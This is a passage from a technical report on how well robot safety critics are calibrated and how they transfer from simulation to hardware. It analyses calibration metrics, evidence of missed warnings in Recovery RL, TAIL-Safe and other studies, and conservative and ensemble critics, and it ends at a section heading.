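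A late warning can therefore come from the critic's discount and threshold rather than from miscalibration. With its current settings, even a perfectly calibrated da Vinci critic would warn only five steps before a collision. If that is too late to stop the arm, the engineer should change the discount or the threshold, because better calibration won't help.

### Measures of error

A reliability diagram is the most informative way to show miscalibration. To make one, the engineer sorts the logged actions into bins by risk score and plots each bin's mean label against its mean score. For a perfect critic, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. Points above the diagonal mean the critic understates the risk.

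Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ actions, with mean score $\bar q_b$ and mean label $\bar y_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b - \bar q_b\right|$$

ECE averages the absolute values of the gaps, so it discards the direction of the error. A critic that understates every risk by 0.1 gets the same ECE as one that overstates every risk by 0.1, though the first is much more dangerous, so the signed gaps are worth reporting too.

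The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) splits it into a calibration term and a term for how much outcomes still vary among cases with the same score. The second term is necessary because a predictor that always outputs the average failure rate is perfectly calibrated but gives safe and dangerous actions the same score. The paper also proves that, for predictions made during an episode about whether it will succeed, the policy's value function has the lowest expected Brier score. A safety critic is a discounted version of that value function for failure instead of success, so its training target is already close to the one that minimizes the Brier score, but over simulated outcomes.

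Two other measures do not use the size of the score. The missed-warning rate is the share of violations that come without a warning. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

Multiplying every score by 0.4 leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same, but it can stop a critic from ever warning. One of the simulated block-extraction settings in Recovery RL has a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35. With these values, an accurate critic first warns six steps before an inevitable failure. If its scores are multiplied by 0.4, it never warns, because even an inevitable failure at the next step scores only 0.34.

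In an invented example, the discount is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. A robot runs 200 episodes with the critic's interventions switched off, and an engineer picks one action at random from each episode.

| Range of scores | Actions | Mean score | Mean label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 140 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 to 0.28 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

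The scores are 0.4 times what they should be. No action's score reaches the threshold, though the 20 actions in the last row have an average label of twice the threshold. The ECE is only $0.7 \times 0.03 + 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.087$. Adding 1,800 uneventful actions with scores and labels near zero would lower it to about 0.009 without changing the critic's error on the dangerous actions. An ECE averaged over everything a robot does therefore mostly measures the critic's calibration on uneventful actions.

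Real predictors can also rank well while being poorly calibrated. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), removing the part of the training loss that targets calibration raised ECE from 0.04 to 0.14 in simulated manipulation, while AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.87 and the Brier score rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. The paper's main measure is the false-negative rate, on the grounds that a predictor with excellent AUROC but a badly placed threshold is not fit to deploy.

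### What recent papers measure

Most recent calibration work on robots concerns vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, report ECE, the Brier score, reliability diagrams and negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. They compare a policy's confidence with its eventual success in 500 simulated episodes per set of tasks. They stayed in simulation because collecting enough real data for a meaningful ECE would be "prohibitively expensive". Francis-Meretzki and colleagues include recordings from a real Franka arm and track the Brier score at successive points in the episode.

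Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, object that AUROC, the usual metric, counts alarms as correct even when they are raised after the failure has begun. They measure the share of failures detected by the time the failure starts, and plot it against the false-alarm rate, up to 40%. On a real robot, their detector's average early-detection rate over that range was 47.6% for tasks it had trained on and 25.8% for a task it had not. Raising alarms at random at the start of each episode would give 20%, so the detector did not do much better than chance on the new task.

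*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) measures how a model's calibration changes in new settings. The model watches video of a finished attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded, so it judges failures after they happen rather than predicting them. AUROC fell from 0.993 on test runs with a familiar type of robot to 0.890 on runs from unfamiliar labs and robots, while ECE rose from 0.032 to 0.148. Chen warns against taking the model's probabilities at face value in unfamiliar settings.

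*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares a safety critic's mean prediction with the discounted safety cost that followed, which is the right kind of label, and finds a rank correlation of 0.773. But a rank correlation, like AUROC, would be the same if every prediction were multiplied by 0.4.

Liu and colleagues trained their forecaster only in simulation and then ran it on a real arm, which makes their work the closest of these papers to the case this report covers. They report success rates over 50 trials for each method and wrench size, and the share of successful trials that included a retry. These figures don't show whether a retry rescued a failing attempt or interrupted a good one. None of these papers gives a calibration error for a simulation-trained safety critic on hardware.

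### Outcomes that nobody sees

The robot never executes a blocked action, so the log contains a score for that action but no label. If the filter blocks 50 of 1,000 proposed actions, the number of false alarms could be anything from 0 to 50. In Recovery RL, the only executed actions with scores above the threshold come from the recovery policy, which picks actions for their low risk. The right-hand side of the reliability diagram therefore shows results for the recovery policy's actions and gives very little evidence about the actions the filter blocked.

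Missed warnings are easier to count because the robot executed those actions, but the log has to include the time of the first warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues report the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was active, and they note that violations caused by late warnings from the critic are then counted as failures of the recovery policy. Recording the number of steps between the first warning and the violation, and comparing it with the warning distance above, would separate late warnings from recovery failures.

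The violation signal can also be wrong. A simulator records when two objects touch, but on the da Vinci robot, a separate neural network had to infer collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions. If such a detector misses light contacts, the labels undercount violations, and a critic that understates the risk looks accurate. Human labels don't solve this problem, because 65 of the 200 community videos in Chen's test had no clear outcome.

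### How many episodes are enough

Suppose a robot completes 100 independent episodes without a violation. A robot with a true violation rate of 3% would have a 4.8% chance of doing this, because $0.97^{100} = 0.048$. The result therefore rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In general, the upper limit after $n$ episodes without a violation is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such episodes.

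Measuring how often a critic misses violations takes many episodes, because only the failures count. To show with 95% confidence that a critic misses fewer than 10% of violations, an engineer needs at least 29 violations, all preceded by a warning ($0.9^{29} = 0.047$). A robot that fails in 5% of its episodes would need about 580 episodes to produce them. Some methods avoid the need for failures by using only successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its alarm thresholds this way, which limits false alarms on new successful runs drawn from the same conditions but does not limit missed failures.

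Logging every step adds much less information than the number of steps suggests. If a robot runs 100 episodes of 200 steps each, the log has 20,000 scores, but all the steps before a fall get their labels from that one fall. If labels from the same episode have an average correlation of 0.5, the 20,000 steps estimate the average label only as precisely as 199 independent steps would. Zollo and Zemel handle this by resampling whole episodes when they compute their error bars, which is also the right approach for safety critics. Resampling still can't account for conditions that never varied, so error bars from 100 episodes on one floor don't include the variation between floors.

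Bins with few actions also make ECE too high. If 20 independent actions each have a 0.5 probability of failure, the observed failure rate will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfectly calibrated critic would show an error of about that size. Wider bins reduce this noise but can hide errors that cancel within a bin.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate this chance with Bayes' rule. If a critic catches 80% of failing episodes and raises false alarms in 10% of the others, and 5% of all episodes fail, only about 30% of its alarms are correct. On a robot that fails in half of its episodes, 89% of the same critic's alarms would be correct.

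### Ways to recover missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to let the robot carry out every action the task policy proposes while the critic only scores them and a person supervises with a stop button. This gives labels for actions that the filter would have blocked. But a good supervisor stops the robot before it crashes, so the outcome of the stopped action remains unknown. If the supervisor stops the robot too readily, counting each stop as a violation makes the critic look too optimistic, but counting stops as safe is worse.

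Silent running also changes the controller by switching off the recovery policy. The robot then fails more often than a Recovery RL score implies, so an accurate critic appears to understate the risk.

Letting a small random share of blocked actions through, with the recovery policy left on for the steps that follow, is a better match for the critic's score. The score describes what happens when the robot takes an action and then continues under the usual controller. If the robot executes one in ten blocked actions, chosen at random, the engineer counts each of their outcomes ten times when computing averages. Because the robot deliberately takes actions that its critic has flagged as dangerous, this method is acceptable only where failure does no harm.

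Engineers can sometimes design a test so that violations do no damage. In an additional test on the da Vinci robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues replaced the physical obstacles with an invisible zone that the instrument had to stay out of. Entering the zone counted as a violation but broke nothing. In Liu and colleagues' task, a failed insertion only means lifting the wrench and trying again. For a legged robot, a safety harness or padded floor might prevent damage from falls, though a harness that takes some of the robot's weight changes the dynamics.

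Harmless failures, such as entering a virtual zone, can test whether the critic correctly predicts the arm's motion, including the effect of slack in its cables. They can't show what happens when the instrument catches on something solid, and contact is one of the things simulators get wrong.

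## What robot experiments show about missed and late warnings

The most direct hardware evidence of missed warnings comes from a critic trained without a simulator. In their Recovery RL experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded what share of violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. In those cases the critic had raised the alarm but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, while the remaining violations came without an alarm.

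### Missed warnings without a simulation gap

The model-free recovery policy in this table reacts directly to the current state, while the model-based one plans ahead with a learned model of the dynamics.

| Task | Setting | Share with model-free recovery | Share with model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Simulation | 0.828 | 0.858 |
| Block extraction | Simulation | 0.954 | 0.983 |
| Block extraction beside a moving arm | Simulation | 0.550 | 0.269 |
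| Maze seen through a camera | Simulation | 0.717 | 0.583 |
| Obstacle avoidance on the da Vinci | Real robot | 0.000 | Not run |

On the real robot, the critic missed every violation. Late warnings can't explain this, because they count as failures of the recovery policy, not as misses. The critic's settings don't explain it either. They allow five steps of warning before a collision that is certain to happen, compared with two in the simulated maze, where the recovery policy was active for 83% of violations.

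Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the critic limits performance on the da Vinci task. Lack of data may be part of the reason. The da Vinci critic had 6,000 pretraining transitions, 649 of them with violations, while the critic for the camera-based maze, which also worked from images, had 20,000, 3,466 of them with violations. The da Vinci images were only 48 by 64 pixels, and slack in the robot's cables made the instrument's position slightly uncertain. The algorithm already takes the higher of two critics' estimates, which should make missed warnings rarer.

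The physical result comes from three runs. Its share of 0.000 covers only the violations that still occurred, not those the recovery policy prevented. Suppose a robot heads for a collision 100 times, its critic raises the alarm 90 times, and the recovery policy always succeeds. The ten remaining collisions all happen without an alarm, so the share that happen with the recovery policy in control is zero. If the critic stays the same but the recovery policy fails half the time, 45 collisions happen with the recovery policy in control and ten without, and the share rises to 0.82. The da Vinci critic probably did prevent collisions, since Recovery RL traded off successes against violations about three times as efficiently as the next-best method on the robot.

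Even an exact critic allows actions with a small risk, so missed warnings alone don't prove miscalibration. The da Vinci critic is miscalibrated only if the robot collided more often than the critic's scores implied. Checking this requires the scores and outcomes of all the allowed actions, which the published shares don't include.

The da Vinci result shows that a critic trained on a robot's own data can miss collisions. When a simulation-trained critic misses one on hardware, the simulator may therefore not be the cause. To isolate the simulator's effect, researchers would need a second critic trained on real data for the same robot and task.

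### A critic trained in a digital twin

TAIL-Safe, a system by Ahmed and Begum, moves a critic from simulation to hardware. It monitors a policy that imitates human demonstrations on a Franka arm in two tasks, picking a specific candy out of a cluttered workspace and moving an object to a bowl. The simulation is a digital twin that takes about 20 minutes to make using Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a scene from photographs as soft coloured blobs. Ahmed and Begum ran the policy in the twin about 500 times per task while shifting and turning the objects and adding noise. About 40% of these runs failed.

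The critic's score is a signed margin. At each step, a small network combines measures of how visible, recognisable and graspable the object is into a single number $h$, which is positive if the step looks fine. The training targets $y$ then work backwards from the end of the run, which counts as +1 for a success and −1 for a failure:

$$y_t = \min(h_t,\ \gamma\, y_{t+1})$$

One bad step lowers the targets of the steps before it, and every step of a failed run has a negative target. During operation, a score below zero triggers a correction. A warning is missed when the score stays positive in a run that goes on to fail.

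Ahmed and Begum ran the critic on the real arm without fine-tuning, in 50 trials of each task with it and 50 without. The arm succeeded in every trial with the critic, while they report success rates without it of 25% for the candy task and 20% for the bowl task. (A quarter of 50 trials is 12.5, so either the 25% or the trial count is approximate.) The difference is far too large to be luck, and it is good evidence that a critic from a digital twin can trigger useful corrections on hardware. It is weaker evidence of the critic's accuracy, since unnecessary corrections would not show up as failures. Fifty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%.

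The real arm needed slightly more corrections per run than the simulated one, 0.80 compared with 0.63 for the candy task and 0.85 compared with 0.70 for the bowl task. Ahmed and Begum attribute this to sensor noise, but the number of corrections varied enough between runs that the difference could also be due to chance.

Ahmed and Begum report an AUROC of 99.3% for the critic, almost certainly measured in the twin. The figure comes from 270 runs of the candy task, but the hardware evaluation included only 100 trials of that task, and they built the twin specifically to collect failures without risking the robot. The network that produces $h$ was trained on a set of 270 runs with the same split of 152 safe and 118 unsafe, so some of the test runs may also have been used for training.

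Most of the states in these tests also seem to have been easy to classify. On a larger set of 480 runs, $h$ alone, which does not look ahead, matched the full critic's AUROC of 0.999. Missed warnings are more likely in states where $h$ is still positive but the run later fails. The critic's scores for those states differed from its scores for safe states by 0.93 standard deviations. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC would be about 0.74.

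The paper also reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, which is hard to interpret because the critic's score isn't a probability. It gives conflicting figures for how early the critic warns of a failure, 8.2 steps (410 ms) ahead in the main text and 23 ms ahead in the appendix. At 20 control steps per second, a warning 23 ms ahead would come too late to change even the next action.

Ahmed and Begum list "8% of grasp failures in reality that the twin predicted as successes" among the system's limitations. They suggest that the critic's safe region may be slightly too generous near contact. This is the closest any of these hardware studies comes to showing that a simulation-trained critic understates risk, but the wording is ambiguous. It could mean that 8% of real grasps failed after the twin predicted success, which is hard to reconcile with a 100% success rate unless the arm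 sometimes fumbled a grasp and tried again. It could also mean that the twin had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed. Those failures would then probably come from the trials without the critic, about 78 of which failed, so 8% would be six cases or fewer.

Either way, the explanation is plausible. The twin reproduces how the scene looks and how the arm moves, but it doesn't model contact or friction, so a grasp that looks perfect in the twin can slip on the real robot.

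### A running quadruped

The estimator that He and colleagues trained in simulation for the Go1 also relies on the sign of its score, but there the high values are the dangerous ones. The recovery policy takes over when the value reaches a threshold just below zero. The value satisfies

$$V(s) = \gamma\max\{\zeta(s),\,\min\{l(s),\,V(s')\}\} + (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s),\,\zeta(s)\}$$

Here $\zeta$ is positive in a collision, $l$ is zero or less once the robot reaches its goal, and $s'$ is the next state if the fast running policy stays in control. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the value is zero or less exactly when the running policy will reach the goal without a collision. With discounting, the second term can only raise the value, so an exact estimator would err towards false alarms.

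This built-in caution applies only to the simulated dynamics, because $s'$ comes from the simulator. If the real robot slides farther than the simulated one when it turns, it can hit an obstacle even after the estimator gave a value well below zero.

At most three of the 30 hardware runs failed. If there were three failures and all were collisions, the true collision rate could be as high as 24%, which is above even the simulated rate without the safeguards. Thirty runs are too few to show whether the simulated rate holds on the real robot, and the obstacles also differed from those in simulation. The success rate also doesn't show whether a failed run involved a missed warning, a late one, or a takeover that came in time but didn't help.

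In *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, some of the same researchers tried to help the system adapt to changing physical conditions (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They added a network that estimates physical parameters such as the robot's payload and the friction under its feet, which are often unknown and can change over time. This could help the system tell slippery floors from ordinary ones.

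### Forecasting failed insertions

In Liu and colleagues' wrench-and-nut experiment, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again when the forecaster predicts failure. The forecaster was trained on 10,000 simulated episodes with the largest of five wrenches.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version that ignores the robot's observations and retries once so much time has passed that success is unlikely, judging by the simulated episodes. Comparison with this timer separates the benefit of forecasting from the benefit of simply trying again. The totals below combine the three wrench sizes they tested on the real arm.

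| Method | Successes in 150 real trials | Successful trials that included a retry |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 139 | None |
| Timer | 145 | About 26 |
| Learned forecaster | 148 | About 12 |

The improvement from 139 to 148 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the timer's five failures and the forecaster's two could easily be. Most of the gain may therefore come from retrying at all, so the success rate is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were.

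Without retries, the arm failed in 11 of 150 trials, so a perfect forecaster should have intervened in about 11. The learned forecaster intervened in about 12 of the successful trials and the timer in about 26, so the timer probably interrupted more attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

However, matching totals can hide both missed failures and false alarms. Without retries, the arm failed in four of 50 trials with the smallest wrench. With the forecaster, it failed in two, and only about one of the successful trials included a retry. This could mean the forecaster missed failures with the wrench least like the one it had trained on, but the numbers are tiny. Liu and colleagues give retry rates only for successful trials, so it isn't clear whether the arm received a warning in the failed ones.

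### Changing the friction in simulation

Researchers can use a simulated robot in place of a real one by training a critic under one set of physics and testing it under another. This leaves out everything the simulator doesn't model, but it shows the effect of a single known change.

Srinivasan and colleagues raised the simulated quadruped's foot friction by 25% when fine-tuning SQRL. They present the result as evidence that the method works when the dynamics change, but they give no fall rate for this test in the text. The fall rate of around 5% that they report comes from a separate test at a higher speed. The friction test therefore doesn't quantify how much a dynamics gap raises the risk of falling.

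Even a fall rate would not directly measure the critic's error, because the policy was still learning as the friction changed. In a simulator, researchers could test the critic more directly by saving a state, running the same action from it hundreds of times at the new friction with the policy fixed, and comparing the discounted failures with the risk score. Doing the same for blocked actions would reveal false alarms that don't appear in a real robot's log.

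Srinivasan and colleagues found signs of false alarms when the task changed. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube further than before, the critic sometimes made the policy too cautious. The hand dropped the cube less often than a hand without a critic, but did worse at the task.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar friction test and did publish failure rates. In their standard simulated test, the wrench slid over the nut without friction. They then set the friction to 1, which made the nut more likely to turn when the wrench touched it. Averaged over the five wrench sizes, the failure rate rose from 3.8% to 9.1% without retries and from 2.6% to 4.4% with the learned forecaster.

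The forecaster therefore remained useful when the physics differed from the standard test. But the timer, which uses no information about the wrench or the nut, had a failure rate of 6.0% at the higher friction. It achieved about two-thirds of the forecaster's improvement over no retries.

### Which results test the warnings

Most of the hardware results above include outcomes but not the critic's output, so they can't be used to compare predicted risk with observed risk.

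| Study | Where the critic learned | What the main results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Real robot | Whether an alarm was active at each violation, on hardware |
| Ahmed and Begum | Digital twin | Predictions against outcomes, almost certainly in the twin; task success on hardware |
| He and colleagues | Simulation | Collisions and task success in simulation; task success on hardware |
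| Liu and colleagues | Simulation | Task success, plus retries in successful trials, on hardware |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Simulation | Falls, dropped objects and task reward, in simulation only |

The 8% figure from Ahmed and Begum is the only partial exception among the simulation-trained critics. It compares real grasps with the twin's predictions rather than with the critic's scores. The da Vinci shares connect violations to warnings, but they only reflect whether each score was above the threshold, so a score of 0.049 before a collision counts as the same mistake as a score of 0.001.

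### When the warning comes in time and recovery fails

A violation after a timely warning is a failure of the recovery policy, and a more accurate critic might not prevent it. Simulated results in Recovery RL suggest that such failures can be common. In block extraction, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of violations, though it may have caused a smaller share because some warnings may have come too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the robot could use the critic's alarm to call a human supervisor.

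TAIL-Safe's comparisons show that a critic can detect danger well and still be little help in escaping it. Its recovery method changes the proposed action in whatever direction raises the critic's score fastest. Ahmed and Begum also trained a more conventional safety classifier, which detected unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.987. But in 97% of unsafe states, small changes to the action barely affected the classifier's score. Recovery succeeded only 6.9% of the time with this classifier, compared with 100% with their own critic.

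Those percentages come from recorded data. A correction counts as a "success" if it raises the action's score above zero, and no robot has to carry out the action. On a real arm, a correction could raise the score and still fail, for example because the object slips out of the gripper.

Recovery can also fail in two other ways in the design of He and colleagues. An estimator error can make the system choose the wrong velocity command after the alarm. Even if the command is right, the recovery policy, which was also trained in simulation, may turn the robot too slowly to avoid the obstacle if the feet slip. A correct alarm doesn't prevent this second failure, because the estimator predicts whether the running policy will succeed, not whether the recovery policy will.

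Some recoveries probably transfer to hardware more easily than others. Lifting a wrench off a nut moves it out of contact and into free space, where simulators are usually more accurate. A quadruped running at 3 m/s has to brake or swerve by pushing against the ground, so its recovery depends on friction, which may have caused the problem.

Engineers can test the recovery policy separately by triggering it at fixed distances from an obstacle, regardless of the critic's score. Suppose it avoids a soft test obstacle in 19 of 20 trials when triggered five steps away, but in only 8 of 20 when triggered three steps away. A collision after a three-step warning would then be mostly due to the warning coming too late, while a collision after a five-step warning would suggest a problem with the recovery policy. Running the same test in simulation would show how much of the policy's failure rate comes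 from the real robot's dynamics.

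## Training critics to overestimate failure

If a simulation-trained critic tends to underestimate risk, one remedy is to train it to overestimate it. A conservative critic is a safety critic whose training pushes its risk scores upwards, so that most of its mistakes are false alarms. This can greatly reduce failures in simulation, but it helps with a dynamics gap only if training raises the scores enough where the simulator is wrong.

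### A training term that raises risk scores

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, borrow a technique from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset. A Q-function trained this way tends to overrate actions that the data rarely contain. Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering the estimated reward of those actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign, so the technique raises estimated risk instead. Their critic minimises

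$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the replay buffer, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $y$ is the right-hand side of the safety-critic equation. The squared term is the usual critic loss. Minimizing the bracketed term raises scores for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the data. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much the bracketed term counts.

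For a critic that is a simple lookup table, setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the push:

$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

where $\beta(a|s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$. Suppose a walking policy now picks a long stride 30% of the time, but only 10% of the recorded actions are long strides. With a weight of 0.05, the score of a long stride rises by 0.1. If the percentages were the other way round, the score would *fall* by 0.033.

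The critic's average score over the current policy's actions never goes down, but its scores for individual actions can. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes the same limit in the original method, whose theorem does not bound the value of every action. This limit matters for a safety filter because the filter checks one action at a time.

The increases also build up, because each target $y$ includes the raised scores of later states. An average increase of 0.01 per step grows to 0.022 at a discount of 0.55. At the discount of 0.99 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues use, it grows to 1, which is also where they cap the scores.

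### The filter and its changing threshold

During training, the agent rejects and resamples actions as in SQRL. In the practical version, it draws up to 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest score, even if none passes.

Choosing the lowest of many noisy scores brings back the selection error. If 100 candidates are equally risky and their scores have independent errors, the lowest will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the conservative term has to add 0.125 just to cancel this error.

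The threshold changes after each round of training:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$$

where $\chi$ is the allowed chance of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate the agent had in the previous round. In the main experiments $\chi$ is 0.03, so the threshold can never exceed 0.0003. That is extremely strict. Episodes last 500 steps, and a certain failure 500 steps away scores 0.0066, about 20 times the highest possible threshold. If more than 3% of the previous round's episodes failed, the threshold is negative and no correct score can pass. The agent therefore probably spent much of its training taking the least risky of its candidates, with the threshold making little difference.

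### The failure bound

The critic also shapes the policy, which trains under a penalty for estimated risk and can change only slightly in each update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the updated policy's chance of failing in an episode satisfies

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- $\chi$ is the allowed chance of failure.
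- $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes.
- $\Delta$ is how far the critic overstates, on average, the extra risk of the new policy's actions compared with the old policy's. More overestimation lowers the bound.
- The last term is the price of changing the policy. $\kappa$ limits the size of each update, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

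With the published settings ($\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$), the last term is about $1{,}400\,A_{\max}$. The only general limit the paper gives for $A_{\max}$ is 2, so the bound on a probability is about 2,800. Overestimation could cancel this only if $\Delta$ were above 28, which is impossible when scores lie between 0 and 1. The last term adds less than 0.01 only if $A_{\max}$ is below about seven millionths. The theorem shows whether each quantity raises or lowers the failure rate, but at these settings it doesn't limit that rate.

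According to a further theorem, the total number of failures during training grows only with the square root of the number of steps if the allowed chance of failure shrinks over time. The proof drops the last two terms of the bound together, which is valid only if overestimation outweighs the effect of changing the policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

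### Results in simulation

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorems are. They cover five simulated domains: a point agent and a car avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it, the same arm keeping a block inside a boundary, and a Laikago quadruped walking without falling. Each result comes from four random seeds.

The conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the agents learned their tasks about as well or better. A comparison method that used 20 critics in place of the conservative term also reached a failure rate near zero, but much later than the conservative critic did.

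Lowering the allowed failure rate reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with the allowed rate set to zero, quite a few failures occurred, mostly early on, because the critic needed examples of failures before it could predict them. Failure rates dropped below the allowed rate after about 500 episodes. In the car task, giving the critic 1,000 labelled transitions at the start cut failures further, which suggests some of the early failures are avoidable.

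Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, although the lookup-table formula implies a hundredfold difference in the push. The cap on scores might explain this. The filter and the small policy updates might also account for most of the performance, which a run with a weight of zero could have tested.

All of this took place in simulation, with no physical robot, and each critic faced the same physics in training and in use.

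### Why the guarantee does not transfer

The conservative term protects against actions that the data cover poorly. It does not account for friction, motor delays or anything else the simulator gets wrong. The target $y$ still uses the next states in the data, so if those come from a simulator, the critic learns to overestimate the simulated risk. Its estimate is an upper bound on the real risk only if the increase is at least as large as the error from the dynamics gap, and training does not adjust the increase to match that error.

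More simulated data can remove the protection. If the data come from the current policy, $\pi$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so the increase in estimated failure is close to zero, but the dynamics gap is as large as before.

In the earlier example with a constant chance of failure, the critic scored an action at 0.167 when the correct score on the robot was 0.375 and the threshold was 0.3. Raising every score by 0.133 brings this action to the threshold, and any larger increase blocks it. But if another action has a correct score of 0.2 both in simulation and on the robot, the same 0.133 increase moves it to 0.333, and the filter blocks an action that it should allow.

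The simulator ranks the two actions in the wrong order, so no threshold can block the dangerous one and allow the safer one. Raising both scores equally keeps that order and has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Raising them unevenly could fix the order, but only if the increase were larger where the simulator is wrong. With a weight of 0.05, the lookup-table formula raises the first score by 0.133 when the policy picks the action 3.7 times as often as the data do. That ratio, and therefore the increase, is the same on carpet and on a polished floor.

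Overstating the cost of failure doesn't solve this either. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) points out that a cost estimate can be too high at every step and still give too low a total when the transition probabilities are wrong. In the same example, counting each fall as 1.5 falls raises the simulated score to only 0.25. The paper's method adds a second margin for errors in the transitions, but it learns those transitions from the environment it controls. A simulator alone gives no basis for choosing the size of that margin.

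### Two critics, many critics and worst cases

Other methods combine several estimates without changing the training objective. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) takes the higher of two critics' scores, which works well against the selection error. In the earlier example, every action had a true risk of 0.30, but the lowest of ten scores averaged 0.22. Using the higher of two independent critics' scores for each action raises that average to 0.27, and using the highest of four raises it to 0.30, which matches the true risk.

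*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the highest of four critics' estimates and calls this a "deployment-time heuristic" rather than a guarantee. Wu and colleagues add a multiple of their critics' standard deviation as a margin. They found that the resulting estimate was roughly an upper bound on the true cost, but they checked this in the environment where the critics had trained.

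These calculations assume that the critics' errors are independent, but critics trained in the same simulator share their most important error. For example, if feet never slide on the simulated floor, every critic learns that feet don't slide. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common setup in which the critics have the same architecture and learn from the same experience but start from different random weights. Disagreement among these critics reflects how much the starting weights matter.

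Suppose twenty critics score the underrated action at 0.167 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding two standard deviations raises the score to only 0.187. Reaching the correct score of 0.375 would require adding about 21 standard deviations.

Disagreement is more useful in unfamiliar states, where the critics extrapolate differently. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses disagreement in this way, but among models that predict what happens next rather than among critics. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* also targets unfamiliar actions, raising their scores until the average reaches a set limit. Both methods could help once a slip has put the robot in a posture that the simulation never produced, but they could miss the step that caused the slip if it resembled steps in the simulation.

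A distributional critic learns the whole range of possible outcomes, so the algorithm can score an action by the average of the worst ones, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) describes an early version in which the user can change how cautious the policy is after training. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) apply CVaR to safety costs and report the lowest cost in seven of ten simulated tasks. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) trains a simulated quadruped on the worst half of its outcomes, but its critic predicts task reward rather than failure.

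Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts only for unlucky outcomes that occur in the simulator. Averaging the worst half of simulated outcomes can at most double a risk score, because no outcome counts as less than zero. That may not be enough if real failures are four times as likely as simulated ones. CVaR also misses any kind of failure that never happens in simulation, because it isn't among the outcomes being averaged.

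The table below shows how each method would score the two actions from the example, with the threshold still at 0.3. The rows for several critics assume independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Method | Dangerous action (correct score 0.375) | Safer action (correct score 0.200) |
|---|---|---|
| One exact critic | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| Every score raised by 0.133 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Highest of two critics | 0.195 | 0.228 |
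| Highest of 20 critics | 0.260 | 0.293 |
| Average of the worst half of outcomes | 0.325 | 0.382 |

The last method blocks the dangerous action, but it also blocks the safer one. The safer action gets the higher score in every row.

### The cost of excess caution

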